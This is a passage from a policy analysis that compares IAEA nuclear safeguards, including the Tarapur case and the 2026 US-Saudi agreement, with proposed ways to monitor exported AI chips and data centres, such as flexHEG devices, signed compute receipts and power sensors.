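Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg. It should have 500 kg left. If it measures only 497 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

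At an ordinary power reactor, inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies, so none should be unaccounted for. Accounting works much less well at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium. A large plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With a measurement uncertainty of 1%, 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could go missing without being detected through accounting alone. Inspectors therefore rely heavily on surveillance at such plants.

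The agency owns, or at least controls, the surveillance equipment. Inspectors photograph the random scratches inside a traditional metal seal before using it, then compare the scratches with the photograph when they remove the seal. Some cameras and electronic seals send encrypted data to the agency, so inspectors don't have to wait for their next visit to check it. In 2023 the IAEA monitored 165 facilities through remote data transmission. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field that year on 3,136 verifications, or about four and a half days each.

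The workload has stayed similar since. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's 2025 figures as nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals. The agency also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, up from 1,768 in 2023.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

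Careful accounting reveals little about material that a country never declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings at the same site. In response to this failure and to North Korea's concealment, the IAEA finalised an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997.

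Under the protocol, a country must tell the agency about more of its activities, including research and uranium mining. Inspectors can visit places that support the nuclear programme but contain no nuclear material, such as a factory that makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They can come at short notice, take environmental samples, and ask to visit undeclared places to resolve a question. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, counts 144 states with a protocol in force, as well as Euratom, the European nuclear authority.

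The protocol lets the agency reach its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use and that there is no sign of a hidden programme. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with protocols. The agency could not reach it for Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from checking some declared material.

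Outside inspectors also cannot force a country to let them in. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to an IAEA (2026) report. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) found that the agency stopped verification under Iran's safeguards agreement after 28 February. The agency had already been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which it had measured in detail before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. The agency's board can report a country to the UN Security Council, but a permanent member can veto any action there.

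### The rights that stay with the seller

The IAEA took over the routine inspections, but the seller kept some of its rights. American cooperation agreements are called 123 agreements after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which sets nine conditions for major nuclear exports. Three of the rights they preserve are the most relevant to exports of AI infrastructure.

**Consent.** The buyer needs American approval to enrich or reprocess material that the United States supplied or that American equipment produced. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type that splits most easily. Power reactors generally use uranium at up to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. But enriching uranium to 5% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths.

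If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the United States can demand the return of its exports. This legal right is strong but would be hard to enforce, because the United States would need the buyer's cooperation to remove tonnes of highly radioactive fuel. It has apparently never tried.

**Fallback inspections.** American nuclear exports must stay under safeguards for as long as the buyer has them. Many agreements therefore require the two governments to arrange equivalent inspections if the IAEA stops its own. The buyer still has to let the inspectors in, and a government that has just expelled the IAEA is unlikely to admit American inspectors.

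### Tarapur after India's nuclear test

The longest test of such rights took place at Tarapur, a power station north of Mumbai where General Electric built two reactors in the 1960s. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply enriched uranium for 30 years, and India promised to run the reactors on American fuel. India could reprocess the used fuel only if both governments agreed that safeguards on the work would be effective. The IAEA took over the inspections in 1971.

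In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from another reactor, which Canada had supplied in return for a promise of peaceful use, without the right to inspect it. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that barred nuclear exports to countries like India unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. After a grace period, the law also applied to existing agreements. India refused, arguing that Congress could not rewrite a deal the two governments had already made. President Carter approved more fuel in 1980, and the Senate let the shipments go ahead by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the two countries settled the supply problem by having France provide the fuel instead.

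The American rights had mixed results. Washington withheld its consent to reprocessing, and used fuel piled up at Tarapur. India claimed that the Americans' failure to supply fuel had released it from the restriction, but apparently never acted on that claim while the agreement lasted. So the right of consent restrained India, although the two governments never agreed on whether it was still valid.

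The threat to cut off fuel achieved less. India's weapons programme used other reactors, so losing American uranium for Tarapur did little to slow it. India tested more weapons in 1998 and never accepted comprehensive safeguards. In 2008 the United States resumed nuclear trade anyway, with inspections only at the facilities that India listed as civilian.

The IAEA's inspections at Tarapur outlasted the American supply contract. They continued when France took over supplying the fuel, and when the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, India arranged with the agency to keep them, which it could do without conceding anything to Washington. American inspectors would have been a much easier target for Indian anger, and the United States might have lost the ability to monitor the fuel when it stopped supplying it.

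### The Saudi agreement of 2026

The US agreement with Saudi Arabia also relies on the IAEA, but gives the agency less access than the Additional Protocol would. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on 20 July 2026. His Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed on 22 July, and Washington announced the deal the same day. It would last 30 years and allow the sale of American reactors worth tens of billions of dollars.

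Talks had gone on for more than a decade, largely because Saudi Arabia would not adopt the protocol or give up enrichment. The UAE accepted both conditions, together known as the "gold standard", for its 2009 agreement.

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | The United States may end cooperation if the UAE does it | Possible after a two-year joint study, with both governments' written agreement |
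| Additional Protocol | Yes | No; a bilateral safeguards agreement instead |
| Where the extra inspections apply | Across the country | At "covered sites" where the two countries cooperate |
| Access to undeclared sites | Inspectors can ask for it | Apparently no new right; the parties would consult |

The IAEA would carry out the extra Saudi inspections, and its board must approve the arrangement before cooperation starts. At covered sites, inspectors would have much the same powers as under the protocol. They could arrive with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already on site, and take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia would also have to give the agency a ten-year plan for its fuel activities.

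But the seller and the buyer decide which sites are covered. This is partly a return to the practice of the 1960s, when inspections applied to what had been exported. Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards would still cover its declared material everywhere. If the agency suspected a hidden centrifuge plant 100 km from any covered site, it could request a special inspection under those safeguards. It has hardly ever used that power, and North Korea refused its request in 1993.

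Enrichment under the deal could go up to 5% after the first study and up to 20% after a second. One reported option is a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and run on Saudi soil without letting Saudi staff see the technology, which would be an extreme form of retained access. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could leak anyway, and that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down. American ownership would not help much then, since the plant could not be shut down and removed quickly.

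*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. Two side letters that may contain the details remain secret.

### The arguments for and against the deal

The administration's case is partly commercial. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises exports and jobs, and says the agreements uphold "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". Davenport's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* (2026) describes an earlier report to Congress, which argued that American involvement would keep rivals out and bring influence in countries that host American reactors.

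Supporters also have a fair point that few agreements meet the gold standard. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that only two of the 26 American agreements now in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet it. But she corrects Wright's suggestion that only two partners had adopted the Additional Protocol. All but Argentina and Brazil have adopted it, and those two have their own regional inspection system.

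The Arms Control Association mainly objects that the bilateral arrangement is designed to catch diversion from known sites, while the greater danger is a secret site. The association has found no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its commitments, but Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that the country would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. That threat makes Saudi Arabia an odd choice for the first American agreement in years to omit the protocol.

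The argument about rivals is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. Chinese and Russian companies are among the bidders for the first two Saudi reactors and would probably ask for fewer assurances. But neither country has supplied enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia. Russia also prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor, which gives it a reason not to help customers make their own. An agreement doesn't guarantee American sales. No US company has sold a reactor to India since the 2008 agreement.

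The concessions may also spread. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), the UAE can ask to amend its agreement if another Middle Eastern country gets better terms. The UAE has a good record under its existing, stricter terms. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that it has received the IAEA's highest assurance for four years running. A seller that relaxes monitoring for one buyer, as Washington also did with chips for G42, should expect others to ask for the same.

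The administration sent the Saudi agreement to Congress on 24 August. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session, not counting long recesses, unless Congress blocks it. Democrats have introduced resolutions of disapproval in both houses. On 1 December their Senate sponsors expected a vote within days, but The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) described the resolution as unlikely to pass both houses. President Trump could also veto it.

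The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement is expected to take effect later in December, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and could still attach conditions to exports. Trump has added his own condition, that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords and so recognise Israel, but the agreement does not mention it. Saudi Arabia therefore cannot be sure what conditions will apply when it receives its first reactor.

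### Uranium can be weighed, but computing leaves little behind

Proposals for an international AI inspectorate often use the IAEA as a model, and some of its methods would suit AI chips well. Exporters and importers could report each shipment separately, and an inspector could look for mismatches. An outside body could own the cameras and seals in a data centre, which would reassure a buyer more than a portal on NVIDIA's platform. Iraq's example also applies, because an inspector could count 10,000 declared chips perfectly and still miss smuggled ones in another building.

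The analogy weakens once inspectors move from counting equipment to checking its use, because nuclear work leaves physical traces and chips keep no such trace of the work they have done. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, and the amounts of americium in the agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

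Logs might help, and chip-hours can be accounted for somewhat like plutonium, as G42 has proposed. But nuclear accounting works because inspectors can weigh the stock again, while an unrecorded chip-hour leaves nothing they can check later. If the operator's records show that the chips were idle last Tuesday, the inspector needs independent readings from that day to contradict them. Monitoring of computing would therefore have to be continuous or depend on signed records from the chips themselves, whereas nuclear inspectors can often manage with periodic visits.

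Inspectors of AI data centres would also have less time to detect misuse. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month and of used fuel within three months. In the imagined data centre, the start-up's two-month training run could begin and end between quarterly visits. Anyone with a trained model's weights can also copy them to another country in hours, so unlike stolen plutonium, the weights can be in several places at once.

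Confidentiality is also harder to protect at a data centre. An inspector there would want to know who uses the computing power and for what, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power station has no need to know who uses the electricity. The limits that West Germany and Japan won in 1971 protected the operator's secrets, but a data centre also holds the secrets of its customers, who are not parties to the agreement.

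Nuclear inspectors also know what they are looking for. The NPT forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons, and finding uranium enriched to 90% in a country that declared only reactor fuel is alarming whoever owns it. Governments have no comparable agreement on what AI must not do, and a cancer research institute could exceed the computing threshold in the American rule of November 2026 as easily as a weapons laboratory could.

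## Who else could hold the access: the host country, an outside inspectorate or joint control

Two governments that cannot agree on a full list of things AI must not do could still agree to check one narrow fact, such as how much computing power barred customers received. The host country, an outside body or a device that neither government controls could do the checking instead of the exporting state. This would make the buyer less exposed to its supplier.

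### Letting the host country check

The host country can already enter the building, seize records and punish an operator that lies. In a host-run scheme, a local regulator would keep the customer records, investigate who owns each customer, and send the exporting state regular reports. The reports could give totals and suspected violations without naming lawful customers. Malaysia's planned monitoring law could become the domestic part of such a scheme.

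A host may shield its own firms, or overlook violations by customers that earn its data centres a lot of money. Random re-checks would make it riskier for the host to do either. Suppose the host's regulator has cleared 400 customers, eight of them wrongly. If the exporting state could pick 20 at random each quarter and review their files with the regulator, each check would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of the eight. Over a year the chance would be about 80%, and the exporting state would still not see most customers' files. But a random draw cannot include a customer that the operator never declared, so the scheme would also need some way to account for all the chips.

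An independent auditor might be easier for both governments to accept. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) lists three parties that could carry out export checks: BIS, the exporting company, or an outside auditor that BIS accredits. No accreditation system exists yet. An auditor paid by the operator also has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. The two governments could reduce this problem by accrediting auditors jointly and assigning them to sites at random.

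### An inspectorate for data centres

Several proposals would have an international body do the monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track chips and verify their use. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Inspectors who could check an American or Chinese data centre could also check an exported one, although neither proposal is mainly about exports.

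Outside inspectors are less common in arms control than the IAEA's fame suggests. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In agreements between two countries, the parties checked each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among several countries, a body created by the treaty did the checking in 26% of mechanisms and another outside body in 21%. *Who Watches?* recommends starting with direct government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate. Exporters could similarly start with joint checks by the seller and the host.

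Recruitment would be difficult. Uppsala University (2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Still, 100 engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, far less than the billions a single large customer spends on chips. Many of the inspectors would not need to be AI engineers, because their job would be to count chips and check seals.

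Inspection rules would also go out of date quickly. The 1997 protocols for chemical weapons inspections largely still work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A treaty could therefore set the questions that inspectors may ask and let a technical board revise the methods they use.

An inspectorate would be slow to create, but it could start work before the technology is perfect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concluded that governments could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says low-tech methods would probably be critical if governments needed a system sooner. It also recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and military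 sites, so that inspectors would see less that is unrelated to their work.

### Sharing control of the chips

Under joint control, neither the seller nor the buyer could read data or disable chips alone. The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, smaller processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could count the chip's work, encrypt data and sign statements. If anyone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. The design would be public so that any government could examine it.

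Joint control over reading the logs is fairly simple in principle. The device could encrypt them so that opening them requires two keys, one held by each government.

Joint control over shutdown is harder. As Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner can block a "stop" signal before it reaches the chip, so the only reliable off switch is a licence that expires unless somebody renews it. The effect of such a licence depends on how many signatures a renewal needs. Suppose the exporting state, the host country and a neutral body can each sign:

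| Signatures needed for renewal | Who could stop the chips by refusing to sign | What happens if one signatory does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one of them | The chips stop |
| Any two | Any two together | The chips keep running |
| Any one | Only all three together | The chips keep running |

A joint-control rule that requires all three signatures would let the exporting state shut down the data centre on its own by withholding its signature, even though the rule sounds like the most cautious option. A buyer should prefer a rule that requires any two.

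In an emergency, that rule could leave the exporting state unable to act if the neutral body sided with the host. Even if two signatories agreed to stop the chips, they would have to wait for the current licence to expire, which would take 45 days on average with a 90-day licence. A one-day licence would shorten the wait, but a fault in the signing system could then stop a hospital's machines within a day. Joint control is therefore better suited to slow disputes, such as what to do about an operator that keeps breaking the rules. In an emergency, the operator or the host's police would have to cut the power.

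Petrie and colleagues also suggest a "bill of rights", a basic set of uses that would stay available after a licence expired. It could cover small clusters, or particular models that the signatories had approved in advance. The hospital group in the imagined data centre could then keep running its model during a dispute. However, the signatories could not reliably correct a mistake in these permissions later.

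Rival governments might still distrust a guarantee processor made by the other side. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest fitting two, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They imagine this raising the cost of the security hardware from perhaps 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, which would add $20 million on $400 million of chips.

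These arrangements are still only proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and puts shared cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative". It has no prototype, and its proponents have not settled what to do when a signatory fails to respond. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) leaves approval by several parties to future work. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If they started in January 2027, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

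### Proving one fact about 10,000 chips

A guarantee processor could also help a data centre prove a single fact without disclosing its records. In the scheme Petrie and colleagues describe, devices sign receipts for the work they do, and a program combines the receipts so that only the final claim has to leave the data centre.

Suppose two governments agree that barred customers must receive less than 100,000 chip-hours a month from the imagined data centre. The check for June could work like this:

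1. The governments agree on who counts as barred and on the program that will add up the receipts. Each of them reads the code and keeps a digital fingerprint of it.
2. An approved checker investigates each customer's ownership and issues a signed digital pass. The pass says "barred" or "not barred" and carries a random number instead of a name. The bank, the hospital group and the tax ministry get "not barred". The start-up with a parent company in Shenzhen gets "barred".
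3. Whenever a job runs, the guarantee processors sign receipts for the chip-hours it used and the type of pass. They also sign receipts for idle time.
4. At the end of the month, the program adds up the receipts inside a sealed computing environment. It finds 62,000 chip-hours for barred customers, 6,330,000 for everyone else and 800,000 idle, which makes 7,192,000.
5. The program compares this with the site's capacity. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips can supply 7,200,000 chip-hours, so 8,000 are missing. Even if barred customers used all of them, their total would be only 70,000.
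6. The program signs one sentence, that barred customers received less than 100,000 chip-hours in June. The exporting state checks the signature and the fingerprint of the code. It also checks that the answer includes a random number it sent for June, so the operator cannot reuse an old one.

The exporting state learns nothing about the bank or the hospital, and does not even learn how much computing the start-up used. The fifth step makes the claim credible, because without it an operator could leave out unfavorable receipts. The site's records can have small gaps, but it could not prove the claim if 38,000 or more chip-hours (about 0.5% of its capacity) were missing.

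The agreement would also have to cap how often the exporting state could ask. If the state could keep changing the limit and asking again, about 17 yes-or-no answers would reveal the barred customers' exact total. The agreement should also say what happens if the program cannot confirm the claim. An auditor might open the barred customers' receipts and investigate the missing hours, while the other customers' records stayed sealed.

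### What the governments would have to trust

The final signature is only as good as everything behind it:

| What they must trust | What could go wrong | Partial protection |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identities | A front company gets a "not barred" pass | Random re-checks of ownership |
| Makers of the chips and guarantee processors | A hidden flaw produces false receipts | Public designs, tests of finished devices |
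| Signing keys | Someone who copies a key forges receipts | Devices that erase their keys when someone opens them |
| Software | The program miscounts or reveals too much | Review of the code and of every update |
| The list of chips | Unlisted chips produce no receipts | A chip register, site inspections |

Customer identities are probably the weakest part. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their devices could not establish who really benefits from a job. If the start-up hid its parent company from the checker, the final claim would be false even if every receipt were correct. The devices would also be poor at detecting misuse by a lawful customer. A program that searches for software flaws does much the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

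Testing can help detect cheating by the makers, but mostly when it is large-scale. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors thoroughly tested one in every 1,000 finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. The chance would be about 1% if only ten devices were compromised. Ten would be too few to hide a large training run but might be enough to steal a model's weights.

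FlexHEGs were originally supposed to enforce the rules on their own, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The designers now think that at least the early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of owners and locations. So even this design would expose the buyer in some of the ways the Chip Security Act would.

### What engineers have built so far

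Researchers have built parts of such a system, but not all of it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes the main options. Current chips offer confidential computing, but it depends on trust in the chipmaker, and present versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents, and they require less trust in hardware. They have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than the work they check, though this gap is closing.

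A third option is to repeat a sample of the work on a separate, trusted machine and compare the results. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot of this on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway that would help an inspector choose that sample. The gateway would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and calculate a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything that passed through. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. The inspector could then pick some hashes at random and require the operator to put the matching data through a sealed checking facility. If the operator had changed the data, the hashes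 would no longer match.

If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there were. The gateway would also work with existing AI chips and would not need a processor that both sides trusted. It is still a design, but its inventors think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It would make the results of a secret job hard to send out, as long as someone guarded the building against hidden connections, but it would not directly stop the job from running.

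The best measured result comes from a much simpler device, a current sensor. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped one to the supply of a single H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned what permitted work looked like (running a model or sitting idle) and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds. An outside inspector could own such a sensor, and it would reveal little about a customer's data. But the test covered only one chip running a small model, and the program could fail without warning if the operator had corrupted the recordings it learned from.

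Lucid Computing, a start-up, is preparing a tougher trial with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the trial will test claims about where computing runs, how customers use it and which model is loaded. The institute will choose the attacks without showing Lucid its plan, and the results will become public even if the system fails.

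Within 18 months, the project aims to estimate computing from power readings with an error of at most 10%. In the imagined data centre, that error could be 720,000 chip-hours a month, more than seven times the agreed limit. Power readings could therefore help expose a large hidden job, but they could not replace the receipts. Lucid Computing calls the planned system "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

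### Attacks and false alarms

Every device an inspector adds gives attackers something new to break into. Ansari replies that it is enough for tampering to leave evidence an inspector can find. A well-equipped state might be able to open and alter one chip, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive and hard to hide. This argument works well for large training runs but is weaker for protecting model weights, since a thief may need only one compromised device.

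Overlapping checks would also help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. A cheat would have to get past all of them. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies. Each extra check would also let outsiders see more of the buyer's data centre, so the paper proposes limits on the checks, including a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement.

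False alarms may be a bigger everyday problem than attacks. Kimpson's sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 sensors raised false alarms that often, they would produce about 27,000 a day. Inspectors would soon learn to ignore alarms and could then miss one caused by real cheating.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a working draft of a verification system for rival states, accepts that a mismatch does not reveal whether it was caused by cheating or a fault. The draft calls for an agreed series of deeper investigations to determine which it was. One critic called this the least developed part of the proposal. Diplomats could start work on this part now, because they can negotiate who investigates a mismatch, and how, before the devices exist.

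### Terms that a buyer could accept

A buyer's best protection is a design that prevents the seller from reading the buyer's data or stopping the buyer's chips on its own, because a later government can override a promise. If some access remains, the exporting state should sign the terms along with the company, because the company's promise would not bind its government.

The buyer should be able to inspect the monitoring code and refuse any update it has not tested. This would rule out one option in the flexHEG proposal, under which a chip would stop working unless its owner installed an update about every three months. Petrie and colleagues think the best way to keep the devices from reporting home against the owner's wishes is probably to use them only to verify claims, without forced updates.

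The two governments should publish the terms of the access, including its purpose. The terms might allow checks for diversion and barred customers but forbid the exporting state to use the results in a trade dispute or pass them to its intelligence agencies. A buyer could not fully verify that the results were kept from those agencies, which is another reason to let only totals leave the site.

The buyer should get written notice before any restriction, with the reason and the name of the official responsible. Thirty days' notice would be reasonable in most cases. Any emergency exception should be narrow and should expire within days unless someone independent confirms it.

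The buyer also needs a way to appeal. Each government could appoint one member of a panel, and those two members could choose a third. Essential services should keep running while the panel decides, because winning an appeal does little for a hospital that has already gone two months without its machines.

The access should have an end date. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", which a chip's owner accepts for a fixed period and cannot cancel early. A three-year commitment would give the exporting state more certainty than the licence conditions it imposed on G42 and then dropped, and the buyer would know when the monitoring would end. The contract must also say that the chips will keep working after that date. Otherwise the exporting state could threaten to let them stop working unless the buyer agreed to another three years.
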